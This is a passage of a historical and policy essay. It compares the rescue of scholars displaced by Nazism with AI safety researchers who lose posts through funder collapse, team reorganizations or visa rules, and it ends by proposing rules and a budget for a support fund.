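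The Gestapo then told Kohn to leave by June 1940 or face deportation to Poland, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Faces of Sisters in Science*. Friends had arranged for Sweden to admit her temporarily if she could prove she had a job waiting in America. On 7 May a telegram to Ladenburg warned that deportation was "a question of weeks". *Laurel Leff ’78 Remembers the Scholars Blocked from Escaping Nazism* (Hunt, 2019) reprints Leff's account of what Ladenburg did next.

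Princeton was out of the question, so Ladenburg went to the American Association of University Women. On 25 May Esther Caukin Brunauer, who worked there, wrote to the presidents of seven women's colleges, including Wellesley, Vassar and Sweet Briar. She called Kohn's problem urgent and asked for a letter of invitation. Meta Glass of Sweet Briar agreed the day after she received the letter, and Mildred McAfee of Wellesley agreed after considerable prodding. The other five made no offer.

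Glass's invitation was for the academic year 1941–42, so Kohn still needed a post for the coming year. The Women's College of the University of North Carolina, which was not on Brunauer's list, offered her one. She now had one-year offers from three colleges. Together they met American officials' requirement of two years' guaranteed work, although no college had promised more than one. Winnewisser writes that in 1940 officials also stopped requiring recent teaching, which Kohn could not have shown. That requirement was in the 1924 act, so they must have started to interpret it more generously.

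Kohn got a Swedish visa because she had been promised an American one, and she left for Sweden in July, a few weeks after the deadline. In October she left Stockholm, took the Trans-Siberian Railway to Vladivostok, and reached America two months after setting out, seriously ill. She began teaching in North Carolina in January 1941 and moved to Wellesley in 1942, apparently without working at Sweet Briar. Wellesley made her a full professor in 1948. The Germans deported her brother Kurt, a judge, to Kovno in November 1941 and murdered him.

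### What persistence could change

Kohn's friends, the women's associations and the colleges exchanged at least 70 letters after the British cancellation. At that rate, the Emergency Committee's 6,000 applicants would have needed 420,000 letters. This is one reason a central office could not do for everyone what Brunauer and Ladenburg did for Kohn.

They helped by writing to enough presidents to find the minority who would say yes, pressing one who had hesitated, and fitting the offers to the visa rules. The deadline probably helped too, since Ladenburg's earlier efforts had brought Kohn no American post. Presidents could postpone an ordinary appeal, but they had to answer this one within weeks.

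Other helpers worked just as hard but placed fewer scholars. Phoebus Levene, a chemist at the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, estimated that he had placed about five of the forty scholars who wrote to him, and he called this good luck. Victor Egon Fleischmann, a stranger to Levene with no friends or relatives in America, wrote to him and apparently got no help. Levene also turned down Regine Kapeller-Adler, who had developed a widely used pregnancy test. She and her family reached Britain, where she found a position at the University of Edinburgh.

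Leff told Horowitz that helping took only "ordinary courage", because an American professor who argued for a refugee risked little more than a few angry letters. That was true for many people, including Brunauer, who did this work outside her job, but Leff's own book describes people for whom helping was harder. The law school at Buffalo told David Riesman, who was untenured, that his refugee work took too much of his time and exposed him to criticism the school could not risk. The Columbia law professor Joseph Chamberlain admitted in January 1939 that he had hardly done any university work for a year.

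### Mieczyslaw Kolinski

Kolinski, born in Warsaw in 1901, compared the music of different peoples. He earned his doctorate in Berlin in 1930 and was an assistant at the city's archive of recorded music from 1926 until 1933, when he moved to Prague. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kolinski, Mieczyslaw*, he fled the Nazis to Belgium in 1938. He may have left a little later, since the abstract of *Mieczyslav Kolinski and German Musicology in Prague Between 1930 and 1945* (2010) describes him as working in Prague until 1939.

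The anthropologist Melville Herskovits took up his case at Northwestern University, which offered him a teaching job. This got him past the point where Brecher's application had failed. He still could not reach America because, as Horowitz puts it, the State Department demanded papers that nobody could complete in a war zone. His career would also have been a problem, because he had been an assistant in an archive and consuls did not count archive work as teaching.

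Kolinski survived by hiding in Belgium for much of the occupation, not through the help of an American committee. He reached American universities more than ten years late, after settling in New York in 1951, and later taught at the University of Toronto. He died in Toronto in 1981.

### Mathematicians, neurologists and psychologists

The SPSL's files cover almost a hundred mathematicians. About one in four found temporary or permanent work at a British university, which was no better than average. Loewenau reports that more than 2,600 scholars had registered with the society by 1945 and that 615 of them, or 24 percent, found a placement in Britain. Another 624 found one in the United States or Canada.

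Many of the other mathematicians went to the United States, most of them with the Emergency Committee's help. The committee supported only about 25 mathematicians, so if "help" means a grant, at most about fifty of them went there. That would leave at least twenty who found academic work in neither country. Some must have gone elsewhere, as Issai Schur went to Palestine, and others never got out. Of the 68 mathematicians in the census of dismissed Jewish academics, 15 had not emigrated by 1945.

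Mathematicians did much better in America than most other refugees. Between 120 and 150 reached the country, although many mathematics departments there were hostile to foreigners and Jews. Leff credits a few prominent men, such as Oswald Veblen in Princeton and Roland Richardson at Brown University, who persuaded departments to hire refugees to fill gaps in American teaching. If the committee paid for only about 25, about four-fifths of these mathematicians managed without its money.

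American psychologists organized later. In early 1939 their professional association circulated a list of about a hundred colleagues in need, and by the end of April the list had grown to 150, a third of whom were already in the United States. Only six psychologists had found posts when the list first went out, and the association's committee claimed 12 placements by the end of the year. American historians did very little for their European colleagues, and hardly any refugee historians came on non-quota visas after an American invitation.

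Effort was only part of the difference between the fields, since a mathematician's work was also easier to judge from abroad than a historian's. But Veblen was sending lists of names to New York in July 1933, whereas the psychologists were still planning their first conference on placements in March 1939. By then, refugees from Austria had joined those from Germany, and the mathematicians had had nearly six years to find posts.

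Loewenau counts 111 SPSL files on neurologists and psychologists, 71 in neurology and 40 in psychology. At least 55 percent of the émigrés found posts in the United States. She calls the society's record a great success for a small organization, and the general figures support her, since the 615 and 624 placements together come to almost half of everyone who registered. She also writes that the society had permanently placed 127 scholars in fields related to neuroscience by 1938, but that is more than the number of files she counts, so 127 is probably the total for all subjects.

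Most of the refugees in Loewenau's files named the United States as their first choice of destination. Still, a great many neurologists and psychiatrists stayed in Britain, and she finds that the government and the medical establishment were relatively supportive of their profession. Refugee doctors in general met more hostility. After the annexation of Austria, the Home Office admitted only fifty Austrian doctors a year, at the British Medical Association's suggestion. Refugee doctors also had to requalify, which took two years in England and one in Scotland. Schacherl, who had paid his own way, wrote in 1942 that he was assisting another doctor for three-quarters of any fee he earned and had hardly seen a patient. The psychoanalysts fared worse in Britain than the neurologists. Of the 120 admitted, only 14 stayed, and 80 went on to the United States.

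### What the committees could have done

Reviewers have mostly accepted Leff's argument. Epstein partly defends the universities in *Refugee Scholars*, where she finds it remarkable that they hired as many refugees as they did, given the prejudice and the usual quarrels over jobs.

The size of the failure depends on whom one counts. Only 944 professors got non-quota visas, while 6,000 people applied to the Emergency Committee. The 944 visas seem less token when compared with the number of scholars who had left Germany and Austria by 1940, which Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory estimates at 1,000 to 1,500 university professors, or nearly 2,000 people including junior scholars and independent researchers. However, some of the visas went to professors from other countries.

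Lack of money explains only part of the failure. The Emergency Committee spent $800,000 between 1934 and 1945, according to Epstein, or about $2,400 for each of its 335 grantees. At that rate, the other 5,700 or so applicants would have cost some $13.5 million, more than the committee could have paid. Supporting another 335 people would have cost less than half of one percent of the value of the Rockefeller Foundation's securities in 1937. But the foundation did not spend all the money it had set aside for refugee scholars that year because too few universities asked for it, so more money would have helped only if somebody had also found more hosts.

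The committees could have looked harder for posts. Three colleges each offered Kohn one year's salary and no pension, and together the offers satisfied the consuls. The Emergency Committee had money, a list of names and contacts at hundreds of institutions, so it could have arranged similar series of short appointments from 1934 onwards. Some scholars would have ended up unemployed in the United States, and American academics would have complained. The committee's friends were already warning it about that resentment, and its caution was reasonable while most of the people it refused seemed to be risking only their careers.

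It is harder to excuse the committees for going along with the universities' prejudices. They put forward candidates who were not "too Jewish" because that was the only way to fill those posts, and a refugee with one Jewish grandparent needed rescuing too. Refusing to deal with Hamilton or Dartmouth would probably have meant one fewer post. Still, a foundation that paid half of a salary had some bargaining power, and the Rockefeller officers could have told Dartmouth that they would fund only Bloch.

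The committees had least influence over visas. They could not make a consul in Hamburg more sympathetic or reopen the Belgian border. The State Department is chiefly to blame in the cases where a host had already agreed, but the universities bear more of the blame for scholars who never found a host.

Leff also says that American academics knew what they were refusing. She told Inside Higher Ed that they read letters from their colleagues and knew when scholars went into hiding and what deportation almost always meant. This is a serious charge against anyone who turned down an appeal like Kohn's in 1940 or later, but it applies much less to the refusals of 1934 or 1936, when Brecher was living in a room at her institute in Vienna and Kohn's director was telling her to stay.

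## How AI safety researchers could lose their posts, and how their case differs from 1933

AI safety researchers try to prevent artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their makers did not intend. They work for AI companies, universities, non-profit organizations and government institutes. No government has dismissed them as a group, but some researchers have lost their funding, and others have had their teams broken up by their employers. A displaced AI safety researcher is one who has lost a post, funding or right of residence for reasons other than the quality of their work.

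### The field, its hosts and its funders

In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, by a rough count from organizations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. About 600 of them did technical research at 67 organizations, and the other 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks at 49. The count may miss some safety staff inside the largest companies. The technical side had been growing by about a fifth a year, so the total is probably higher now. The 2025 count is smaller than the number of academics of Jewish origin whom the Nazi state dismissed, which was 1,370.

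AI safety organizations mostly want experienced people who can work independently from the start, because there are few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. According to an April 2026 estimate, training fellowships in AI safety research will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field in 2025. A displaced senior researcher would probably find a new host fairly quickly, while a displaced junior one would have to compete with the new fellows, much as young refugees in the 1930s competed with young Americans.

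Governments could also host displaced researchers. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has described a network of national AI safety institutes. Some members, such as the EU's AI Office and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, also have duties beyond safety. In Seoul in 2024, governments and companies agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, and the institutes needed technical researchers to work out how to set them. But government jobs usually require living in a particular city, such as Washington or Brussels, and some require citizenship or a security clearance.

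Outside companies and governments, AI safety research depends on philanthropy, and only a few dozen people worldwide decide on its grants. One of the main funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds global health and animal welfare. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) put its annual giving across all causes at more than $750 million. The Long-Term Future Fund is much smaller and makes grants to individuals as well as organizations.

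### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund in February 2022 as part of its charitable foundation. Most of the money came from the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year on work to improve humanity's long-term prospects, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, including 76 for AI work worth about $20 million. Nearly half of the 262 were under $50,000, so many recipients were probably individuals or very small projects.

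Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund's staff resigned the same day, warning grantees that it would probably not honour its commitments. One unnamed person familiar with the fund told Bloomberg News that it would never pay about $90 million of the grants it had promised. If both figures are right and cover the same grants, grantees never received more than half the money.

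Korbinian Kettnaker started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, counting on a Future Fund grant of $158,000. The money had not come when FTX collapsed. His college gave him until 31 January, about eleven weeks after the collapse, to find another source, and he left on 1 February. It isn't clear that his research would count as AI safety, but his case shows how fast a student can lose a place.

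Grantees who had already received their money could not be sure of keeping it. In an American bankruptcy, the court can order people to return payments that the bankrupt company made in the 90 days before it filed. 1Day Sooner, a non-profit working on pandemic preparedness, had received $350,000 in August and decided not to spend it for the time being. About a dozen grantees with between $100,000 and $2 million each contacted the lawyer Mark Felger. By April 2023 none of the grantees he had spoken to had received a formal demand, but FTX had two years from the bankruptcy to make one, so they could not safely use the money to pay salaries.

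Two organizations had avoided the problem. Our World in Data turned down $7.5 million after checking the fund, and MITRE, an American research organization, declined to finalize a $485,000 grant. Neither would tell Bloomberg why. Ridge Barker, a lawyer, argued that non-profits and academics could not be expected to find a fraud that large investors had missed. That seems right for individual researchers, who could not audit a cryptocurrency exchange, but they could still have asked for payment before giving up another job or starting a degree.

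### What other funders offered the grantees

Nonlinear, a small non-profit, offered emergency grants of less than $10,000, with an application form that took under ten minutes to fill in. The money came from its founders and a few donors. Kettnaker's fees and living costs were about £45,000 a year, so the maximum grant would have covered roughly two months. Nonlinear later closed the scheme and referred people to Open Philanthropy and other funders.

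Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, on biosecurity or on building up the community of people concerned with humanity's long-term future. It would consider three groups:

- people who had never received some or all of their money;
- people who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors;
- people whose funding the collapse had disrupted in some other way.

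Open Philanthropy used a short form and at first told applicants to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund and write nothing new. It put urgent applications first and aimed to answer most others within six weeks. It did not offer to insure grantees against demands for repayment. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that such insurance might make a lawsuit more likely, since creditors have more reason to sue someone who can pay.

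Open Philanthropy held displaced applicants to the same standard as everyone else, and it expected to raise that standard. It warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of them. But it promised to consider the value of stability and continuity, which gave displaced people some advantage over new applicants.

The argument for judging Future Fund grantees by the same standard as other applicants is that the fund had chosen them quickly and partly as an experiment, and the other applicants had done nothing to deserve lower priority. But the grantees had made plans based on a promise, and judging them as new applicants ignores the harm of stopping a project halfway. Because the standard was rising, some people would also lose their work for reasons unrelated to any change in its quality. Open Philanthropy's allowance for continuity was a reasonable compromise, though its announcement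 did not say how much weight continuity would get.

Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for long-term causes in the same month, but it protected people it already supported by honouring existing commitments and paying to prevent serious disruption to its core grantees. The Rockefeller Foundation similarly did the most for scholars it knew from its earlier programmes.

Open Philanthropy lists $753,162 for the "career transition plans" of individual Future Fund grantees and records its grants to affected organizations separately. That would have covered fewer than five grants the size of Kettnaker's, which was $158,000, but a few months' support during a job search costs much less than a PhD. The label also suggests that some of the money helped people to move on rather than to finish the work the Future Fund had chosen them for, whereas the AAC mainly wanted to keep its scholars in research.

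The remaining funders had less to give when more people needed it. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available, and calculated that 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year would have failed the new standard. It was spending about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023 and had $992,870 in reserve on 3 July, enough for about one month, much like the AAC in May 1934.

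The Long-Term Future Fund had also received about 45 percent of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later reported that its own available assets fell by half over this period and then recovered half of the loss. Grantees who lost one funder were therefore applying to others that were also short of money and partly depended on each other. The rescuers of 1933 faced a depression, but at least the Rockefeller Foundation's endowment did not depend on the German government that had dismissed the scholars. In AI safety, a fall in technology shares could reduce donors' wealth and eliminate researchers' jobs at the same time.

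### Government institutes with a new brief

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards standards and national security risks. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February.

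Renaming an institute does not remove anyone from their post, but when a government narrows its task, researchers on the dropped topics may have to change subject or leave, even if the institute would be happy to keep them. A count of dismissals would not include them. German officials dismissed in 1933 received written notice under a numbered section of a law, which is one reason historians could later list them by name.

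### Company safety teams

OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times. In 2024 it dissolved its superalignment team, which had been studying how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. In February 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) presents this as part of the same pattern. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that all seven members moved to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist".

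In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, and had moved senior staff to other teams. OpenAI denied this, saying that the heads of its work on cyber, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement risks all report to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain (ETV Bharat, 2026, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, treats the matter as disputed. Both accounts could be partly true if the specialists still do the work but no longer work in one central team.

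In the two cases where the reports describe what happened to the staff, OpenAI reassigned them rather than dismissing them. Achiam and the company's ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, had both left by August, but the reports do not establish that either was forced out. Counting every departure from a safety team as a displacement would therefore exaggerate the problem.

A reassigned researcher still has a salary, colleagues and the company's computers, but may not be able to do safety research in the new job. If they can't, a fund might want to help them continue that research, but they would have to resign to accept its help. Scholars dismissed in 1933 didn't face that choice because they had already lost their jobs.

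### Visas

Foreign researchers can also lose the right to live where they work. The H-1B, a common American work visa for researchers, ties its holder to an employer. Someone who loses the job generally has up to 60 days, three weeks less than Kettnaker's college gave him, to find another sponsor, change to a different visa or leave the country.

Changes in immigration rules can also keep people from moving to a new host. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the United States. The order was to last a year unless he extended it. Researchers already employed in America kept their visas, but an American non-profit that wanted to hire a displaced researcher from London had to pay $100,000 on top of the salary, before the researcher could start.

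### What differs from 1933

The table takes the differences one at a time, and the last column gives their likely effect on someone trying to help.

| | Scholars displaced from 1933 | AI safety researchers | Effect on rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to life | The Nazis murdered about 6 percent of the Jewish academics they had dismissed in Germany | None in the events above | Easier, though it is harder to raise money |
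| Numbers | 1,370 Jewish academics dismissed in Germany; 6,000 applicants to the Emergency Committee | About 1,100 in the whole field in 2025 | Easier |
| Employers | Mostly universities and research institutes | Companies, non-profits and government institutes as well as universities | Easier |
| Computing power and unreleased models | Many needed a laboratory or library, which a good university had | Some need expensive computing, or models that only one company has | Harder for experimenters, little different for others |
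| Confidentiality | Most could show their publications to referees | Company staff may be unable to describe their best work | Harder |
| Remote work | Rarely possible | Often possible | Easier |
| Visa routes | American non-quota visa for professors with recent teaching; otherwise quotas | Several work visas, most of which need an employer or sponsor | Easier to qualify, but with less time after losing a job |

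#### Danger and sympathy

In 1940, Rockefeller officers feared that their judgments about scholarship might also decide who lived. A fund for AI safety researchers can turn people down without that fear, because rejected applicants can usually go home, wait for another post or take a different job. Many technical researchers could probably find well-paid work building AI systems. Losing their posts would then harm safety research much more than their own income, so a funder would have to ask whether an applicant was likely to leave the field without help.

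The same facts make it harder to raise money. The AAC raised most of its first year's money while the dismissals were still shocking the public. Few people outside the field would feel the same about an engineer whose team had closed.

#### Access to models

A chemist from Berlin could continue most of his work in a good laboratory in Manchester. A researcher who studies how an unreleased model behaves can continue elsewhere only if the company that built it grants access, and no university can supply a substitute. Some experiments can continue on models that anyone can download, if somebody pays for the computing. People who work on theory, law or policy need much less equipment and are easier to place.

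#### Confidentiality and contacts

The AAC could ask specialists about an applicant's published work. A researcher from an AI company may have spent three years on internal reports that outsiders aren't allowed to read, and former colleagues who know how good the reports are may be bound by the same confidentiality rules.

Becker and colleagues found that contacts abroad mattered most for scholars in fields where a foreign university could not easily judge a stranger's work. On that evidence, a company researcher with few publications would depend heavily on people who could vouch for them, as German historians did in 1933. Academic researchers who publish everything are closer to the physicists of the 1930s, who needed contacts less.

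#### Remote work and visas

The American Academy for Jewish Research's non-resident fellowships supported scholars in Europe but left them in danger. When researchers are safe in their own country, paying them to work from there can solve most of the problem. A researcher who has to leave California could keep working for an American non-profit from Toronto or Warsaw. This works less well for government jobs that require people to be on site, and for research on unreleased models, which a company may not let outsiders use from abroad.

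If a researcher does need an American visa, universities and non-profit research organizations have an advantage because the annual cap on H-1B visas does not apply to them, just as the 1924 act's quotas did not apply to professors. The 1924 act required those professors to have taught for the two years before they applied. The H-1B has no such rule, so a researcher who has been out of work for eighteen months can still qualify.

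### Persecution as a forecast

None of the events above was persecution. One funder collapsed because of fraud by its main donor, whom a New York jury later convicted. Governments changed the aims of two institutes, and a company reorganized its staff. The visa order applied to foreign workers in general.

People who worry that AI safety researchers will be persecuted are making a forecast. A government that saw AI as decisive in a contest with another state might treat safety researchers as obstructive, or as a security risk because of what they know. It could cut off their funding, prosecute them for disclosing secrets or stop them from travelling. A company closing its safety team is not evidence that a government will do any of these things.

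Persecution of this kind would also differ from the Nazi dismissals, most of which were based on descent. Nobody could escape the Civil Service Law by changing subject, whereas a researcher whom a government disliked for working on AI safety could escape by giving up safety research for other work.

If such persecution began, several advantages in the table would disappear. Remote work would not protect someone whose own government wanted to stop the research, and a government worried about secrets would probably restrict departures. Otto Meyerhof had a post and an American visa by the summer of 1940, but the French still would not let him leave.

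## Rules and a budget for a fund for displaced AI safety researchers

No government is persecuting AI safety researchers, so a fund set up now would mostly help researchers whose teams have closed, whose donors have failed or whose visas are expiring. The history of the 1930s suggests nine steps for such a fund, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Step, in order | Strength of the historical evidence | How failure would show |
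|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether the fund protects people or research, and budget the two apart | Strong that officers confuse the two; nobody tested separate budgets | Staff praise weak research so that they can help someone in trouble |
| 2. Register people and referees beforehand | Moderate | Most applicants are strangers to the fund on the day they lose their posts |
| 3. Write criteria that juniors can meet | Strong that rank rules shut juniors out; weaker that juniors repay the money best | Grantees have many more years of experience than applicants |
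| 4. Pay hosts a falling share of the cost | Weak | Hosts ask for a third year of money |
| 5. Agree at the start what follows the grant | Moderate | Researchers learn in the last month that they have no job |
| 6. Help the first people who move to bring in colleagues | Strong, but the effect was small | No former colleague of a grantee finds a post within a year |
| 7. Begin visa work early | Strong | Researchers with offers lose their right of residence before they can start |
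| 8. Record refusals and follow them up | Strong | The fund does not know what became of the people it refused |
| 9. Fix an end date | Weak, and the cases point both ways | The trustees keep renewing the fund without looking at its results |

### Before anyone loses a post

The Rockefeller officers never settled whether they were saving scholarship or lives, and by 1942 at least some of them had relaxed the criteria for people in danger. An AI safety fund would seldom face a choice that grave, but it would meet researchers whose work is ordinary and who have eight weeks to leave the country they live in. If the fund has only one budget, an officer must either overrate their work or refuse them. A separate budget for need would let the fund cover their living costs and legal help, and they could then compete for research posts like anyone else.

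Germany's Philipp Schwartz Initiative, named after the Notgemeinschaft's founder, has different people assess the danger a candidate faces and the quality of their research. According to the Humboldt Foundation's *Philipp Schwartz Initiative for researchers at risk*, outside bodies such as Cara and the Scholars at Risk network can certify the danger, and an independent committee then judges the research and the candidate's prospects. A small fund could copy this by having one person decide on hardship and others on research.

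The main evidence for registering people early is that the American mathematicians, who circulated lists of names from 1933, placed far more colleagues than the psychologists did, who began in 1939. The lists were probably only part of the reason.

An AI safety fund could register researchers while they still have jobs. Each would file a CV, visa status, computing needs and the names of two referees who had agreed to reply within a week. Company staff would need a referee who had read their confidential work and could say how good it was without describing it. The fund would have to keep the register secret, because an employer who saw a name on it might assume the person was about to leave.

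Work piles up if a fund leaves it until a crisis. For the 2026 round of the Philipp Schwartz Initiative, Cara and Scholars at Risk could assess only a limited number of cases and stopped accepting requests on 19 January, 25 days before the application deadline.

The SPSL's staff thought younger scholars were their best investment, though nobody tested this by comparing later careers. Rules about rank excluded many younger scholars, but a scheme can favour senior people without such rules. Aix-Marseille University in France recently set up Safe Place for Science, a programme for researchers leaving American laboratories. The university's president, Eric Berton, says in the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *First international researchers hosted at Aix-Marseille University* (2026) that the programme received 600 applications and that the university has welcomed 31 people,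 most of them established professors of about 50.

Junior researchers do better when a scheme provides for them. Campus France reports that SAFE, a European fellowship scheme for researchers at risk, received 359 applications and made 12 awards to doctoral researchers and 44 to postdoctoral researchers.

Requiring a doctorate, as the Philipp Schwartz Initiative does, would also be a mistake in AI safety. The AI company Anthropic runs a fellowship in safety research that accepts promising people "regardless of previous experience", according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. A displaced researcher could qualify for a funded post under four written criteria:

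- They lost a post, funding or right of residence for a reason other than the quality of their work.
- They have finished at least one piece of research, public or internal, that two referees have read and will vouch for.
- They can continue their research without their former employer's unreleased models.
- No host is willing to hire them now at its own expense.

Under the fourth criterion, the AAC would not have spent money on famous scholars who could have found posts without its help. The fund should also reserve half its places for people with less than five years in research, because referees will nearly always know the senior candidates better.

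### Terms with the host

When an American university in the 1930s hired a displaced scholar with outside money, its costs jumped if it kept the scholar after the grant ended. The fund could make the increase more gradual by paying a researcher's whole cost in the first year, half in the second and nothing after that. There is little historical evidence for this approach, because no rescue organization of the 1930s is known to have used a declining share as a general rule. We therefore don't know whether more scholars would have stayed.

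Some recent programmes ask hosts to pay part of the cost. In its 2020 call, PAUSE, a French programme for hosting scientists from abroad, covered 60 percent of the costs for a large class of applications, or 80 percent for multiple applications. The funding lasted a year and could be renewed once (LIRDEF's *PAUSE Program* (2020)). In 2018 the Humboldt Foundation allowed a third year for the first time, paying for the first half and requiring the host to pay for the second, according to the German science news service idw.

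A falling share would deter small non-profits that can't raise half of a researcher's costs within a year. The fund should let another donor pay the host's half, provided the donor commits the money before the researcher starts.

The host, the researcher and the fund also need to agree on what happens when the grant ends. At Aix-Marseille the contracts run for three years, and Berton said that "then we will see how they are sustained". Before it makes an award, the Philipp Schwartz committee asks whether a new start after the fellowship seems likely. The Rockefeller Foundation asked much the same question from 1935 and had good results, though its cases were hand-picked.

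Few hosts would sign a binding promise of a permanent job, but more might agree to tell the researcher by the fifteenth month of a two-year grant whether the job will continue. Researchers who won't be kept on would then have nine months to look elsewhere, which matters most for those whose visas depend on the job.

When it makes an award, the fund should set aside the full two-year cost so that it can keep its own promises too. The AAC in 1934 and the FTX Future Fund in 2022 both left people depending on money that the funder did not have.

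### Getting people to the post

The best evidence for any of the steps comes from Becker and colleagues, who found that contacts helped academics leave Germany. But the effect was small, about one extra departure for every ten early émigrés, so a fund that placed 20 people might expect two more to follow. The study also measured escape from Germany, which is not the same as finding a research post.

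Introductions are still worth making because they cost little. The fund would ask in a grantee's first month which of their former colleagues had also lost posts, and offer to pay for a visit to the host, as the SPSL paid for visits to America. Recent colleagues helped most in the German data, and there are signs that people from the same department helped more than people elsewhere in the same city. Grantees should therefore name people from their last team rather than everyone they know in the field.

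Visa work should start as soon as someone registers, as the two-year teaching rule and Meyerhof's wait in France showed. Ordinary paperwork is still slow. For the 2026 Philipp Schwartz round, hosts had to request a threat assessment by 19 January, the foundation planned to announce results at the end of May, and funding could start on 1 July, 163 days after the January deadline. Someone who loses a job on an American H-1B visa generally has a 60-day grace period.

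An immigration lawyer should therefore review each registered person's options every year, and the fund should be able to make small awards at any time. According to Fundit's *Programme PAUSE*, PAUSE has three calls a year and a separate emergency procedure for hosts whose candidate faces an immediate threat to life or freedom. An AI safety fund would need a broader criterion, such as a visa that expires within 90 days.

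### Records and an end date

Nobody has traced the applicants whom the committees of the 1930s refused, and modern programmes can make the same mistake. The consultancy Technopolis evaluated the Philipp Schwartz Initiative in 2019 and concluded that it had largely achieved its goals (Humboldt Foundation, *Evaluation of the Philipp Schwartz Initiative*). Technopolis surveyed the fellows, their mentors and the project leaders, and interviewed other people around the programme. Their answers can show how the fellowships worked, but not what would have happened to the fellows without a fellowship.

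The AI safety fund should record whether it refused each applicant on its own judgment or because they lacked a host or a visa. Six months and eighteen months after each refusal, it should ask the applicant whether they are still doing safety research. If refused applicants did as well as grantees, the fund would have reason to doubt that its grants made much difference. With only a few dozen cases the comparison would be rough, and people who had left the field would be least likely to reply.

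The case for an end date is weak, although a fund that renews itself out of habit wastes money, and Willits worried that the Emergency Program was turning into something nobody had intended. If the AAC had closed in 1935, the Austrian scholars displaced in 1938 would have found no office and no register. Closing the Philipp Schwartz Initiative three years after it began in 2016 would also have been a mistake, since it had helped more than 670 researchers at 147 German institutions by December 2025, according to the Humboldt Foundation's *Dossier Academic Freedom and Philipp Schwartz Initiative*.

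Setting a date to stop new awards is safer than setting a date to close the fund. The fund would make awards for three years and then stop unless its trustees published a reason to continue. Existing grants would run to their end on money already set aside.

### The budget

The number of research posts a fund can pay for is

places = (fund − running costs) ÷ (yearly cost × years × share paid).

The yearly cost is the hardest number to choose. Two fellowship schemes publish rates that give a range. MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers in Berkeley and London, offers $6,400 a month for the cohort that starts in January 2027, plus up to $8,000 a month for computing in non-technical work and up to $16,000 in technical work. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over a full year, those rates come to:

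| | Pay | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, non-technical | $76,800 | up to $96,000 | $172,800 |
| MATS, technical | $76,800 | up to $192,000 | $268,800 |
| Anthropic fellowship | $200,200 | about $180,000 | $380,200 |

The average of the three totals is about $274,000. Rounding it up to $300,000 leaves about $26,000 for an employer's taxes and insurance. MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel, so its stipend understates what a person needs to live on. But few researchers would use their whole computing allowance every month.

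Suppose a donor gives $11 million, and the fund puts $1 million into the protection budget and $10 million into the research budget. Running costs take $1 million of the research budget. Each post lasts two years, and the fund pays 100 percent of the cost in the first year and 50 percent in the second, or 75 percent on average. Then

places = ($10,000,000 − $1,000,000) ÷ ($300,000 × 2 × 0.75) = $9,000,000 ÷ $450,000 = 20.

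The protection budget would cover three months' living costs for 52 people at the MATS rate of $6,400 a month if none of it went to lawyers or travel. With those expenses, 40 people is more realistic.

Two European programmes give a rough check on the yearly cost per researcher. According to Fundit's *Safe Place For Science*, Aix-Marseille planned to raise up to €15 million to host about 15 researchers for three years, or up to about €333,000 a year each. The University of Hohenheim's *Philipp Schwartz Fellowship* lists two fellowships of about two years that cost €164,632 and €111,078, or roughly €82,000 and €56,000 a year. A legal scholar who needs only a desk and a salary could cost an AI safety fund about as much as a Hohenheim fellow.

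The next table keeps the $9 million and the two years, and varies the yearly cost and the share that the fund pays.

| Yearly cost of a post | Fund pays 50 percent | Fund pays 75 percent | Fund pays 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $175,000 | 51 places | 34 places | 25 places |
| $300,000 | 30 places | 20 places | 15 places |
| $380,000 | 23 places | 15 places | 11 places |

The same gift pays for 11 to 51 people depending on these two assumptions, so a fund that announced a number of places before settling them would be guessing. Computing makes up $156,000 of the average package. If a company donated the computing, the yearly cost per place would fall to about $144,000 and the fund could pay for 41 places instead of 20. A donor with spare computing could help about as much as one who doubled the research budget.

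#### How many offers to make

If only 58 percent of offers led to an arrival, as in the Emergency Program, the fund would need 35 offers to fill 20 places (20 ÷ 0.58 = 34.5). That rate is pessimistic for AI safety, because many scholars offered grants in 1940 could not cross wartime borders, while a researcher today can often start remotely. At 80 percent, 25 offers would be enough. But AI researchers have better-paid alternatives than the scholars of 1940 did, so more of them may decline.

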